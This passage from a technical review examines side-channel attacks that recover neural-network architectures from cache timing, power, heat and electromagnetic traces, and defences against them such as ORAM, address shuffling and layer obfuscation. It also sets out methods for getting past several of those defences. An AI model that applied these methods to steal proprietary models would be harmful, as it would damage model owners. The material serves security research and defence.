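The figure of 80 is hard to reproduce. The 23 operators of ResNet18 are convolutions, pooling layers and one fully connected layer. None is an Add, so the recovered list doesn't show where the joins are. Even if the attacker knows where they are, the first stage alone has 10 wirings that fit the sizes, and each of the three later stages has several more. Liu and colleagues must have used further rules that they don't describe. The count also assumes that the recovered sizes are correct, and if one operator's size is wrong, the search may exclude the true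 graph.

The same size rule helps correct mistakes. When an operator has no good match in the database, the attacker looks through the next-best matches for one whose input and output sizes agree with most of the three operators before and after it. A person then checks whether the result is a sensible network. This fixed 8 of 11 errors in the L1 results.

### Ambiguities that better decoding can remove

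No recogniser can tell apart two networks that leave the same trace, however much training data it has. The clearest example is batch normalisation folded into a convolution. A network with the extra layer and one without it can compile to identical programs, so an attacker can't recover the designer's original layer list. An attacker who wants a working copy doesn't need that list, because the merged convolution computes the same function as the two original layers.

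The second input to an Add matters much more, since a network with the wrong connection computes something different. This input is clearly visible in an address trace. It appears to be missing from the Edge TPU's electromagnetic trace, although Kurian and colleagues compared only a few small networks. A long skip connection keeps a feature map in memory while other layers run. In a large network, this could force data off the chip and leave a mark in the trace that small networks don't show.

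The joins in ResNet-50's later modules can probably be decoded, though with difficulty. The gaps in the first module lasted around 10 million clock cycles, and even a gap an eighth as long would last over a million. Yan and colleagues checked the cache every 2,000 cycles, so such a gap would span hundreds of checks. The Add takes time in every module, and averaging over many runs might make it visible. The activation function inside a merged operation may also be recoverable. Liu and colleagues don't list it among an operator's settings, but Kurian and colleagues distinguished ReLU from its capped version on the Edge TPU.

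An attacker who also extracts the weights may be able to work out the connections without changing the target. For the layer after an Add, the intermediate results that the attacker checks against the trace depend on which two feature maps the network added, so the correct weights should match only if the attacker also has the correct connections. In the ResNet-18 example, the attacker would try at most 2 sources for the first Add and 5 for the second, or 7 in total. The papers on recovering connections don't test this method, and it would need a signal clean enough for weight extraction, which is much more demanding than recognising layers.

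## Known architectures, unseen architectures and other machines

Hidden connections and merged layers make it harder to rebuild a network piece by piece, but they matter much less if the target copies a published design. The attacker then only has to identify the design, because its published description gives the layers, their settings and their connections. On the count used earlier, specifying ResNet-50 from scratch takes about 155 bits. Picking it from a list of 15 designs takes 3.9 bits, and picking it from a list of a thousand would take about 10.

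### Why a name is often enough

Most developers use a design that others have already tested, and published attacks rely on this. Of the 16 architecture-recovery attacks in the survey by Horváth and colleagues, five rank complete known designs by how well they match the trace. The other 11 recover layers or settings but also assume that the target has a common configuration.

Developers often reuse the weights too. In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained network, freezes most of its layers and trains only the last few on new data. An attacker who identifies the original network can download the weights of every frozen layer.

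Published designs also differ from each other by a wide margin, so the attacker can name the right one from a noisy measurement. DeepRecon, the attack in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that watches TensorFlow functions through a shared cache, counts how often the program calls eight of them. These are its average counts from ten single runs of VGG-19, with the true counts for VGG-19 and VGG-16:

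| | Convolution | Fully connected | Softmax | ReLU | Max pooling | Average pooling | Merge | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, observed | 16.2 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 18.7 |
| VGG-19, true | 16 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VGG-16, true | 13 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The observed counts differ from those of VGG-19 by 1.1 in total and from those of VGG-16 by 9.5. An attacker who rebuilt the network from the raw counts might add a merge layer that doesn't exist, but one who chose the known architecture with the closest counts would correctly identify it as VGG-19.

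DeepRecon recorded 13 image networks 50 times each. Decision trees trained to identify the networks classified each recording through a series of yes-or-no tests on its counts. Over five rounds of testing, the trees identified the exact network 90.5% of the time on average, with the best tree classifying every recording correctly. They identified the network's family, such as VGG or ResNet, 99.4% of the time on average.

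Physical signals can also reveal a network's architecture. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* used a magnetic probe held over a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots and cameras. It tested 15 designs from four families: seven EfficientNets, four MobileNets, three DenseNets and one NASNet. Networks in the same family, such as the three DenseNets, left similar patterns but took different times to run. NASNet took about as long as one of the EfficientNets, but its signal kept dropping nearly to zero. A small neural network could learn to identify the design from a single trace.

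The Nano ran the networks through Nvidia's TensorRT, which merges layers. This doesn't hinder the attacker, because the reference traces come from networks whose layers TensorRT merged in the same way.

### Telling transformers apart by power and heat

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to transformers on a graphics card in a data centre. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each using several "attention heads" in parallel to relate the words of a text to each other. In a translation network, an encoder reads the input and a decoder then writes the output one word at a time. The decoder has more text to process after each word, so the power draw rises in steps.

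Any user of the card can read its power draw and temperature with Nvidia's software. Cloud providers can divide a card among customers, but the sensors measure the whole card, so one customer's readings also reflect the others' work. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded each network 100 times, taking seven readings a second for two minutes each time.

They first trained nine transformers, with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 heads. Their classifier always got the number of heads right. It then got the number of layers right every time for networks with 8 or 32 heads, and 96.25% of the time for those with 16.

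The classifier first had to assign each of eight publicly available language transformers to one of four families. It was right 89% of the time on average, but four of the eight networks belong to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would be right half the time. For eight vision transformers, the average was 84.75%. Within a family, the classifier made no mistakes about heads or layers.

These perfect scores can't show whether the power trace reveals the number of heads or only the size of the network. The Google family of vision transformers has two members, one with 12 layers, 12 heads and a width of 768, and the other with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 1,024. A classifier that had only learned to tell a large network from a small one would score 100% for "number of heads".

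Chaudhuri and colleagues then built a copy of a translation network from the recovered numbers of layers and heads. They had to guess the width of its feed-forward part, the block of fully connected layers that follows attention. Copies with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 produced translations almost equally similar to the original's (93.5, 93.08 and 93.53 out of 100). A useful copy therefore didn't need the right width, but the copy's quality can't be used to find that width either.

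### A network that is not on the list

A classifier of this kind has no answer for "none of these". It turns its scores into probabilities with the formula that DeepCache uses in training, so the probabilities always add up to 100%. Suppose that a target matches all three names on a list badly, with scores of −5, −8 and −9. The first name still gets

e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.94

so the attacker sees 94% confidence in a wrong answer. The probabilities compare the names with each other and don't measure whether any of them fits.

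The attack on the Jetson Nano avoids this case by assuming that the target is one of the 15. The researchers note that they left out ResNets, another well-known family, so the attack would misidentify even one of the most common designs. Chaudhuri and colleagues say they trained their classifiers specifically for known patterns. A vision transformer with 12 layers and 16 heads would match one of the two Google networks in layers and the other in heads, and the classifier would have to label it as one of them.

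DeepRecon's trees would give a wrong name too. A tree that recognises ResNet-50 by its 16 merge layers would also label ResNet-34, which has the same number, as ResNet-50. But the attacker can still use the counts and order of the calls without the tree. DeepRecon's developers rebuilt VGG-16 and ResNet-50 this way. They knew that ResNet-50 is made of two kinds of block, one with four convolutions and one with three, so they could identify each block by counting the convolutions in each stretch of calls.

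The 2018 paper presents DeepRecon as able to generalise to networks that the attacker has not seen. In *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), from the same research group, wrote that DeepRecon requires the attacker to know the target's family and so can't steal a novel design. The later view fits the evidence better, since the trees were tested only on the 13 networks they had been trained on, and the reconstruction relied on published block designs.

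An attacker with an identical device could check an architecture name by running that design and comparing its trace with the target's, much as Kurian and colleagues do for each layer. A poor match would show that the name is wrong but would not identify the actual architecture.

How often the problem arises depends on the target. An off-the-shelf network in a company's camera is probably on the list, but the designs that cost the most to develop are the least likely to be public. Horváth and colleagues also say that many leading closed-source models are modified versions of common designs. A modified network is the worst case for naming because it resembles the original closely enough to be given its name, and weight extraction then fails at the layer the designer changed.

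### Rebuilding designs from their parts

Hong and colleagues therefore set out to recover designs that no list contains. The attacker uses the shared cache to record which PyTorch or TensorFlow functions run, when each one starts, and how often it calls the matrix routines. The method trains no recogniser. It has two steps:

1. List every way of connecting the recorded operations. An operation with two inputs ends a branch, and the program keeps every possible starting point for it.
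2. Remove the candidates whose sizes don't work out. The attacker has timed single operations with many different settings in advance, and looks up which settings would take the observed time.

The first target was MalConv, a network that reads a program file as a string of bytes and decides whether it is malicious. It has one two-input operation, a multiplication, and the first step gave 20 candidates. Only one candidate could turn the network's input of 8 × 2,000,000 numbers into its single output number with settings that matched the times, and it was the correct one.

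The second target was ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image network designed by automated search to run fast on ordinary processors. The trace has too many operations to list every way of connecting them, so Hong and colleagues looked for repeated patterns. They counted how often each sequence of up to nine operations occurred and kept the most frequent ones that obeyed a few rules, such as having a batch normalisation after every convolution. This gave nine candidate blocks, which fit together in 180,224 ways, a search space of about 17.5 bits.

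The attacker then used simple counts to find the settings. In one depthwise layer, the attacker counted 143 calls to a matrix routine, which should be close to the number of channels. Designers nearly always use an even number, so the layer had 142 or 144. The convolution before it had between 20 and 30 input channels, three possible filter widths and two possible strides, so the attacker had to time only about 60 cases. One candidate remained, and its connections and settings matched the target's exactly.

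The reconstruction took 12 hours on an ordinary processor. Hong and colleagues compare this with 40,000 GPU-hours for an automated search, but that figure is for the search that found NASNet. The search for ProxylessNAS reportedly took 200 GPU-hours starting from an existing design. An attacker who could start from the same design would save much less computing time.

The method relaxes the assumption that the target is on a list, but the attacker still needs to know the parts and rules of the design. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the attacker knows which types of layer the automated search could use, that blocks repeat, and that a block has at most nine operations. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker could see most of this in the trace. For MalConv, the tables include filters 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 positions wide, a range that makes sense only if the attacker expects very long inputs.

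Two exact reconstructions are strong evidence that the method can work, but too few to show how often it does. The pattern search would find nothing in a network whose blocks never repeat.

### Counting loops inside an enclave

Park and colleagues tested many more networks with their two-stage attack on SGX enclaves. A recogniser first assigns each instruction to one of 33 groups of functions in Darknet, a library for running neural networks. The second stage identifies layers by comparing the recovered sequence of functions with known ones. Each layer type calls its own sequence, and a convolution with ReLU calls a different sequence from one with tanh. If no known sequence matches exactly, the method takes the closest.

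The second stage finds which blocks of code ran within each function. It uses a hidden semi-Markov model, in which the program moves between states that the attacker can't see, and each state lasts for a known number of instructions. The program can move only along routes that exist in the library's code, and the method finds the most likely route given the measured times.

The settings then come from counting loops. In a fully connected layer, Darknet adds a bias to each output in a loop. If the recovered blocks are

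1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4

and block 3 does the addition, the layer has three outputs. A count like this can give any number, so the attacker doesn't need a list of likely widths. Six functions reveal the number of outputs in this way, so noise in one of them seldom matters, and Park and colleagues got this setting right 100% of the time. Only one function reveals the window size of a max-pooling layer, and they got that right 71% of the time in Darknet and 58% in TensorFlow Lite.

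Park and colleagues trained the method on 300 random networks and tested it on 100 others. Both sets came from one generator, which built each network from one of 24 layer combinations, so the test networks shared their general form with the training networks. They also tested the method on two standard designs that fit none of the 24 combinations. For LeNet, it found every layer type but got the settings of one convolution and one pooling layer wrong. For VGG-7, a small relative of VGG-16, it got all the sizes right but one activation function wrong.

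The two results are encouraging because a method that had only memorised the generator's patterns would probably have done worse. But LeNet has five layers with weights and VGG-7 has seven, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would perform on unusual designs with a hundred layers.

### Filters that are not square

Using a commercial Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA board, Horváth and colleagues tested one of the assumptions that published attacks share, but they did not rerun any of the attacks from start to finish. All the architecture attacks they surveyed assume square filters, although some designs use other shapes.

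The first comparison was between a 1 × 4 filter and a 2 × 2 filter on a greyscale image 224 pixels square. Both have four weights. With a stride of 1 and no padding, the first fits in 224 × 221 = 49,504 positions and the second in 223 × 223 = 49,729, a difference of less than half a percent. The two electromagnetic traces looked almost the same, but their lengths differed slightly. An attacker who considered only square filters would mistake the 1 × 4 filter for a 2 × 2 one and then get the shapes of later layers wrong as well.

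On a 28 × 28 image, a 3 × 4 filter and a 4 × 3 filter both fit in 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications, so the shape equations can't tell them apart. Their traces were still visibly different, so an attacker who has recorded both shapes in advance may be able to distinguish them.

Horváth and colleagues conclude that attackers should consider more filter shapes. That is reasonable, though they compared averaged traces by eye and did not measure how often a classifier would choose the correct shape. Allowing every height and width from 1 to 11 would also enlarge the search by about 3.5 bits per layer, because there would be 121 filter shapes instead of 11.

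They consider other common assumptions safe, but one of these seems too generous. Most attacks that recover activation functions choose only among ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax. This list excludes even some popular designs, such as MobileNetV3, one of the 15 designs on the Jetson Nano, which uses swish in some of its blocks.

### A different machine or software version

Besides running a new network, a real target may be a different unit or model of device from the one the attacker practised on, or it may use a different software version. The experiments described here hardly test these hardware and software differences. The researchers who attacked the Jetson Nano state that they used the same device for practice and attack, and the other papers describe one machine for each experiment.

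How much a change of machine would matter depends on the signal:

- **Function calls.** DeepRecon's developers argue that their counts don't depend on the processor or the operating system, because TensorFlow makes the same calls everywhere. This is plausible, but they tested one version of TensorFlow on one computer, and the attacker needs the same library as the target.
- **Running time.** Time separated the DenseNets on the Jetson Nano, and the researchers fixed the speed of its graphics processor. If the target ran at a different speed, a long network could take as long as a shorter one in the attacker's recordings. TensorRT also times several ways of computing a layer and keeps the fastest, so a new version could change the trace of an unchanged network.
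- **Timing tables.** Hong and colleagues assume the same framework version as the target, and argue that the machines in a cloud are uniform enough for tables recorded in advance.
- **Power and heat.** Chaudhuri and colleagues let the card settle at 28°C before each recording, because a hot card draws more power. They say that a real attacker watching a steady workload wouldn't need to wait. Running other work on the card at the same time lowered their accuracy only slightly.
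- **Instruction times.** Park and colleagues reserved a processor core for the target and fixed its speed. An attacker who controls the operating system, as they assume, can do both. But the attacker must know the exact library version, and a new version means repeating several steps of the analysis by hand.

Some attacks fail or become less effective on other hardware. Park and colleagues point out that SGX prevents an enclave from sharing memory with other programs, which rules out DeepRecon. Recent processor updates also make the energy meter less precise when SGX is on, so the power readings that Gao and colleagues used would be less informative.

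Newer Intel server processors also weaken the cache attacks on matrix multiplication. In older designs, the shared cache holds a copy of everything in each core's private cache. When the attacker pushes data out of the shared cache, the target loses its private copy too and must fetch the data again, which the attacker can detect. In the newer design, the target can keep its private copy, so the attacker may not detect its next use of the data. The cache results in the earlier sections all came from desktop or workstation machines, so they may overstate the danger on these servers.

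### Why the accuracies can't be ranked

The best-known results in this field all sound alike, with accuracies of 90% to 100%. They count different things:

| Attack | Target | Channel | Headline | What the score counts | Overlap between preparation and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRecon, in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* | 13 image networks | Cache timing | 90.5% | Recordings given the right name | Same 13 networks |
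| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 8 language transformers | Power and temperature | 89% | Recordings given the right one of 4 families | Same 8 networks |
| Hong and colleagues | 2 unlisted designs | Cache timing | 0% error | Connections and settings of the whole network | No training networks, but known rules for one design |
| Park and colleagues | 100 random networks for each of 3 libraries | Instruction timing | 93.6% to 97.3% | Share of components right in each network, averaged | New networks from the same generator |
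| Gao and colleagues | 1,152 image networks | Energy meter | 99.75% | Layer sequence, by edit distance | New networks from the same generator |
| Kurian and colleagues | 18 public networks | Electromagnetic emission | 99.91% | Settings right in each network, averaged | No training in advance; same board |

DeepRecon's 90.5% and the 93.6% that Park and colleagues report for one library are close, but they measure different tasks. DeepRecon picks a network from a list of 13. Even a perfect choice supplies only 3.7 bits, less than half of what it takes to specify one convolutional layer on the grid of Yan and colleagues, and the rest of the architecture is already known from the list. Park and colleagues have to find every layer and every setting of a network that they have never seen.

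An average over components also doesn't show how many networks are recovered exactly. Suppose every network has 37 components and the method gets one wrong in each. The average is 36/37 = 97.3%, the figure Park and colleagues report for Darknet, but no network is entirely correct. The same average could come from 90 perfect networks and 10 that are each 73% correct, which an attacker who wants the weights would much prefer.

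Even the three figures from Park and colleagues can't be used to rank the three libraries, because each averages over a different set of questions. The Darknet test has eight activation functions to tell apart. The TensorFlow Lite test has five and leaves strides at their default. ONNX Runtime splits a fully connected layer into two operations.

A fair comparison would run several methods on the same unseen networks and count exact matches. Gao, Xiao and their colleagues came closest to this when they retrained an older method on their own signals, but this put the older method at a disadvantage.

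### Language models on many GPUs

There seems to be no published attack that recovers the layer structure of a large language model while a cluster of GPUs serves it. The language transformers that Chaudhuri and colleagues attacked have at most a few billion weights and fit on one card. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, cite work that identifies architectural details of language models running on phones and similar devices. They consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model that has billions.

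For cloud services, the evidence is about identifying programs and services. Researchers have used leakage from the links between GPUs to recognise which of several known programs was running. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) shows that a network observer can also use the encrypted traffic between a user and a language-model service to identify the service, even when the provider withholds all details of the model.

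The traffic identifies the whole system, though. Its pattern depends on the architecture, the later training that shapes the model's answers, how the system splits text into tokens, and how it generates replies. This training can change the pattern while the architecture stays the same, so two services with different patterns may still run identical layers.

The search itself might be easier for a large language model than for an image network. The layers in a language model usually all have the same shape, so a few numbers describe them all: the number of layers, their width, the number of heads and the width of the feed-forward part. If each of these four settings has 64 options, specifying the architecture takes 24 bits, however many layers there are. Some models complicate this by sending each word through only part of a layer.

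Measurement would probably be the harder problem. Providers split a model across cards, so the power draw of one card reflects only part of each layer or only a few of the layers. They also process requests from many users together, and more requests increase the amount of work just as a wider layer would. An attacker would have to separate the effect of the number of requests from that of layer width before using any of the equations or recognisers described so far.

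## Defences that enlarge the search again

In the best case that Yan and colleagues report, a cache trace cut the search for VGG-16 from about 42 bits to 4. The value of a defence depends on how many of those 38 bits it restores and whether the attacker can remove them again by adapting. Most researchers have tested their defences only against attacks designed for unprotected networks, so they have measured how many bits a defence restores but not how many remain after the attacker adapts.

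### Removing the signal

Cache partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, so the attacker's program no longer competes with the target for space. If the separation is complete, retraining a recogniser can't help the attacker, because its input no longer depends on the network. Mohammadi and colleagues list extra memory use and slower shared systems as drawbacks. The cloud provider has to set up the partition, which doesn't prevent leaks through power draw or traffic to main memory.

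Yan and colleagues rule out the obvious defence in the matrix code, which is to stop cutting large matrices into the blocks that the attack counts. Without blocks, the matrix library would keep fetching the same numbers from main memory and run far more slowly.

Metal enclosures and power filters weaken physical signals and cause little delay, but they add cost. Concrete barely affected the radio attack by Xiao and colleagues, so a building wall is no substitute for a metal enclosure. An enclosure does little against an attacker who owns the device and can open it.

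Masking combines weights and intermediate results with random numbers so that the power draw no longer depends on the original values. Mohammadi and colleagues list it as a defence against power and electromagnetic attacks in general, but it mainly protects the weights, because a masked convolution still takes longer when it has more filters. Protected enclaves can also leak information about layer structure, as Park and colleagues showed by timing the instructions inside one.

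Oblivious RAM (ORAM) can hide a program's memory addresses completely by moving data around so that the observed addresses are unrelated to what the program is doing. This takes at least log N memory accesses for every access the program needs, where N is the number of addresses. With 67 million addresses, that is about 26 accesses instead of one (using base 2), and memory access is already the bottleneck for most networks.

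### Blurring the layer boundaries

A cheaper scheme from the University of Maryland hides only the addresses in use around each layer boundary. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, designed it against the 2018 accelerator attack, which finds a boundary by watching for the first read of something the chip has just written. It combines three techniques:

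- **Oblivious shuffling.** Shortly before each boundary, the chip moves up to a fixed number of stored values to new, secret addresses. An observer sees the same pattern of reads and writes whatever the new arrangement is. Afterwards, the observer can't match a read to the write that produced the value.
- **Randomised address layout.** When the network is compiled, the compiler scatters all its data across memory. This removes the neat, continuous blocks that reveal how much of each kind of data a layer uses, and adds no memory accesses.
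- **Dummy accesses.** Within the shuffled region, the chip reads and writes every address once, whether or not the network needs it. The observer then gets only an upper limit on the size of each feature map and filter set.

The shuffle hides each layer boundary somewhere within a window of time. If the window is 64 clock cycles long, the boundary has about 64 possible positions. An eight-layer network has seven boundaries, which gives up to 64^7 = 2^42 combinations, or 42 bits. Windows of 512 cycles would give up to 63 bits.

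Liu and colleagues then adapted the 2018 attack to their defence. The adapted attack tries every pair of possible start and end points for a layer, works out which sizes each pair allows, and solves the shape equations for each. They measured its difficulty by how many sets of equations there are to solve and how many structures are left to train.

They used four simulated networks with four to eight layers. Without the defence, the attacker solved between 4 and 9 sets of equations and had between 1 and 8 structures left. With all three techniques, both numbers rose by many orders of magnitude and grew exponentially with the size of the shuffle. The cost in extra memory accesses was:

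| Addresses per shuffle | Average overhead | Range over the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.5% | 1.8% to 9.3% |
| 128 | 11.2% | 3.1% to 26.4% |
| 256 | 16.6% | 6.8% to 38.0% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 17.2% to 87.6% |

The overhead depends on the size of the shuffled region relative to the layer, so it is proportionally smaller for big layers. These figures are counts of accesses, not running time, and they exclude any overhead from encryption because most processors have dedicated circuits for it.

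Most defences are not tested even against an adapted attack, as this one was, but the attacker could have adapted further. The count of remaining structures includes shapes that no designer would choose. Suppose the defence leaves 64 possible sizes for the stored output of AlexNet's second layer, from 43,232 to 43,295. One of them, 43,263, equals 3 × 3 × 4,807, so the count includes a feature map 3 wide with 4,807 channels. If the attacker considers only maps at least 8 wide, with a number of channels divisible by 32, only the true size, 43,264, remains. It allows the same two shapes (13 × 13 × 256 and 26 × 26 × 64) that an attacker would find without the defence. Dummy accesses would widen the range, and the rule would fail on a network with unusual filter counts. Still, an attacker who knows designers' habits can remove many of the bits that the scheme adds to the search.

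Repeated runs might remove more of the uncertainty. If the chip draws a new random window every time, the true boundary lies in all of them, so the attacker can keep only their overlap. For k windows of length W, the overlap averages 2W/(k + 1). With 64-cycle windows, that is about 6 cycles after 20 runs and about 1 after 100. The chip could prevent this by choosing each window once and reusing it in every run.

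### Filtering out the noise

Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking this scheme and several others using repeated measurements, leaked design constants and knowledge of similar networks. This required at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

Most defences add some quantity N to the true value X, so the attacker sees X + N. If N is random, the attacker can average repeated runs to get X plus the mean of N. Shrivastava and Sarangi give the example of a defence that hides the first layer of VGG-16 by adding 22,400 on average to a volume of 150,528. The attacker measures an average of 172,928 and must know the 22,400 to recover the true volume. They argue that an insider could leak this number because it is built into the hardware.

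The attacker may be able to find the constant without an insider. The attacker supplies the first layer's input image, so its size, 224 × 224 × 3, is known. Subtracting that size from the measured size gives the constant, which the attacker can then subtract from other measurements wherever the chip adds the same amount.

An attacker can recognise dummy accesses if the chip treats them differently from real ones. In one defence, the dummy writes stood out because the next layer never read them. Another defence, DNNCloak, reads its dummy data back and writes it again, but the values don't change. The encrypted contents of those addresses therefore stay the same, which an observer of the memory can see.

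Shrivastava and Sarangi's alternative, NeuroPlug, compresses the data before storing it, so the attacker sees CX + N, where C depends on how well that layer's data compresses. If the attacker removes N and is left with 100,000 bytes, the true size X could be anything from 150,000 to 4 million bytes, because networks typically compress by a factor of 1.5 to 40. The chip also packs the compressed data into bins of equal size and spends the same time on each bin.

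By their calculation, an attacker who guesses in order of probability faces about 10^70 possibilities for VGG-16, or 233 bits. With the same noise but no compression, the figure is 10^26, or 86 bits. The calculation multiplies the guesses for each layer together, as if the layers were unrelated. This assumption matters a lot, as Yan and colleagues' two totals for VGG-16 showed. If each of the 13 convolutional layers contributes equally to the 10^70, an attacker who guesses one layer per block faces about 10^27 possibilities, which is still far too many to train.

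The other evidence for NeuroPlug is more mixed. In one test, memory traffic under NeuroPlug revealed much less information (0.436 on the measure used) than under the defence by Li and colleagues (0.898), but more than purely random traffic (0.234). When Shrivastava and Sarangi trained the attacker's nine best guesses on small photographs in ten classes, the networks were only 10% to 20% accurate, about what blind guessing achieves. This is suspiciously low, because the substitutes that Duddu and colleagues built with the wrong layers came within five percentage points of their targets' accuracy.

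In simulation, NeuroPlug ran about 15% faster than DNNCloak because it compresses data, which reduces traffic. It adds about 1.6 square millimetres of circuitry to a 5.5-square-millimetre accelerator. An observer can still tell that a skip connection exists, but can't easily tell where it starts. The design doesn't address power or electromagnetic signals.

### Disguising the layers

An owner who doesn't control the hardware can change the network so that it computes the same answers through different operations. *NeurObfuscator*, by Li and colleagues, makes such changes. For example, it adds a convolution with 1 × 1 filters that copies its input unchanged. The ReLU that follows also changes nothing, because the input has already passed through one.

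| Change to one convolution | Operations it adds | Extra time for that convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Leave later steps unmerged | 1 ReLU, 1 batch normalisation | 14–15% |
| Split its filters into two groups | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 21–27% |
| Split its filters into four groups | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 38–49% |
| Add a layer that copies its input | 1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Add a side branch that outputs zeros | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

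Changing every layer would add a lot of running time, so a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for the changes that cause the most recognition errors within a limit on the added time. With 2% extra running time for the whole network, the layer sequence that the recognisers predicted for ResNet-18 was 44 edits away from the true one, which has only 18 layers by their labelling.

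Disguising a layer's settings also added little running time. A convolution with 64 input channels and 128 filters was made to look like one with 207 and 93, which added 2% to that layer's time. The most effective single change altered only how the GPU divides the layer's work into blocks. In some random trials, this caused large errors in the attacker's estimates for about 1% extra time. The compiler can't be relied on to vary the blocks, because it chose the same ones in every tuning run.

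Sun, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining DNN obfuscation to defend against model stealing attacks*, report that rescheduling the GPU's operations is enough to match the best earlier tools. Their algorithm finds an effective schedule in a fraction of the time and needs no knowledge of the attack. Not needing that knowledge is an important advantage over Li and colleagues' method, which picks the disguise that fools a particular set of recognisers and may work less well on others.

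The 44 edits are also a misleading measure of safety. If the tool splits a convolution into four and the recogniser correctly identifies all four, the score still counts three errors. The attacker can train the running network's recovered architecture or use it to look for the original.

*ObfuNAS* (2022) assumes that the attacker reads the disguised architecture perfectly and can train as well as the owner. Under that assumption, a disguise is good only if a copy the attacker trains from it is much less accurate than the original. This defends against an attacker who wants a substitute and accepts the disguised design as real, but not necessarily against one who tries to undo the disguise.

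### When the attacker retrains

Li and colleagues trained their recognisers only on undefended networks. They report no test in which the attacker runs the defence tool on known networks and trains a recogniser on the resulting traces, although their published code would make this possible.

*NeuroUnlock* (2022) trains a model on pairs of disguised and original layer sequences, much as a translation system learns from pairs of sentences. The model then recovers the original sequence from a disguised one. Adversarial attacks based on the recovered networks succeeded 51.7% more often on average than attacks based on the disguised ones. The disguises failed because they were predictable, so the paper also proposes a randomised disguise, ReDLock, which was 2.16 times more resilient to the attack. That ratio doesn't measure how often the attacker still succeeds.

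A defence enlarges the search more when more original networks could have produced the same defended trace. Randomising the disguise isn't enough, because the attacker doesn't need to know which disguise the tool chose. Suppose a trace shows two convolutions with 64 filters each, joined by a concatenation. The original may have been a single convolution with 128 filters, or it may have had two branches. If the two are equally common, the attacker faces one bit of uncertainty. If designers use such branches only 5% of the time, the uncertainty is about 0.3 bits, and ten such places leave fewer than 3 bits, or about seven candidates. A disguise is therefore strongest when it makes the network look like other designs that people actually use.

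*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, 2023) balances the layers so that their traces resemble each other. This is promising against an attacker who retrains the recogniser, since it can't learn a difference that is no longer in the trace. The disguised networks (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32) kept their accuracy, and adversarial attacks on them failed. Perfect balance would add a lot of computation, however, because every small layer would have to do as much work as the largest.

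Nobody seems to have published a test of the energy-meter attack by Gao and colleagues or the radio attack by Xiao and colleagues after retraining on defended traces. The recognisers in both attacks rely on the duration and intensity of the processor's activity in each layer, so dummy operations should disturb them. But if the dummy operations are the same in every run, a retrained recogniser could learn to label them as a separate type.

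Layer-by-layer matching on an identical device needs no retraining. If the defended network runs the same way each time and the grid includes the dummy layers, the attacker's templates will recover them along with the real ones. The defence therefore has to change from run to run. In the Dark Reading report, Kurian suggests inserting dummy operations or randomising the order of the layers, but these are untested proposals. Reordering could help only in networks with branches, because each layer in a plain chain needs the output of the one before.

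Run-to-run changes are particularly awkward on the Edge TPU because it has no if/else instructions to control whether a dummy layer is inserted during a run. The main processor could run one of several compiled versions of the network at random, but an attacker could sort the recorded traces by version and attack just one of them.
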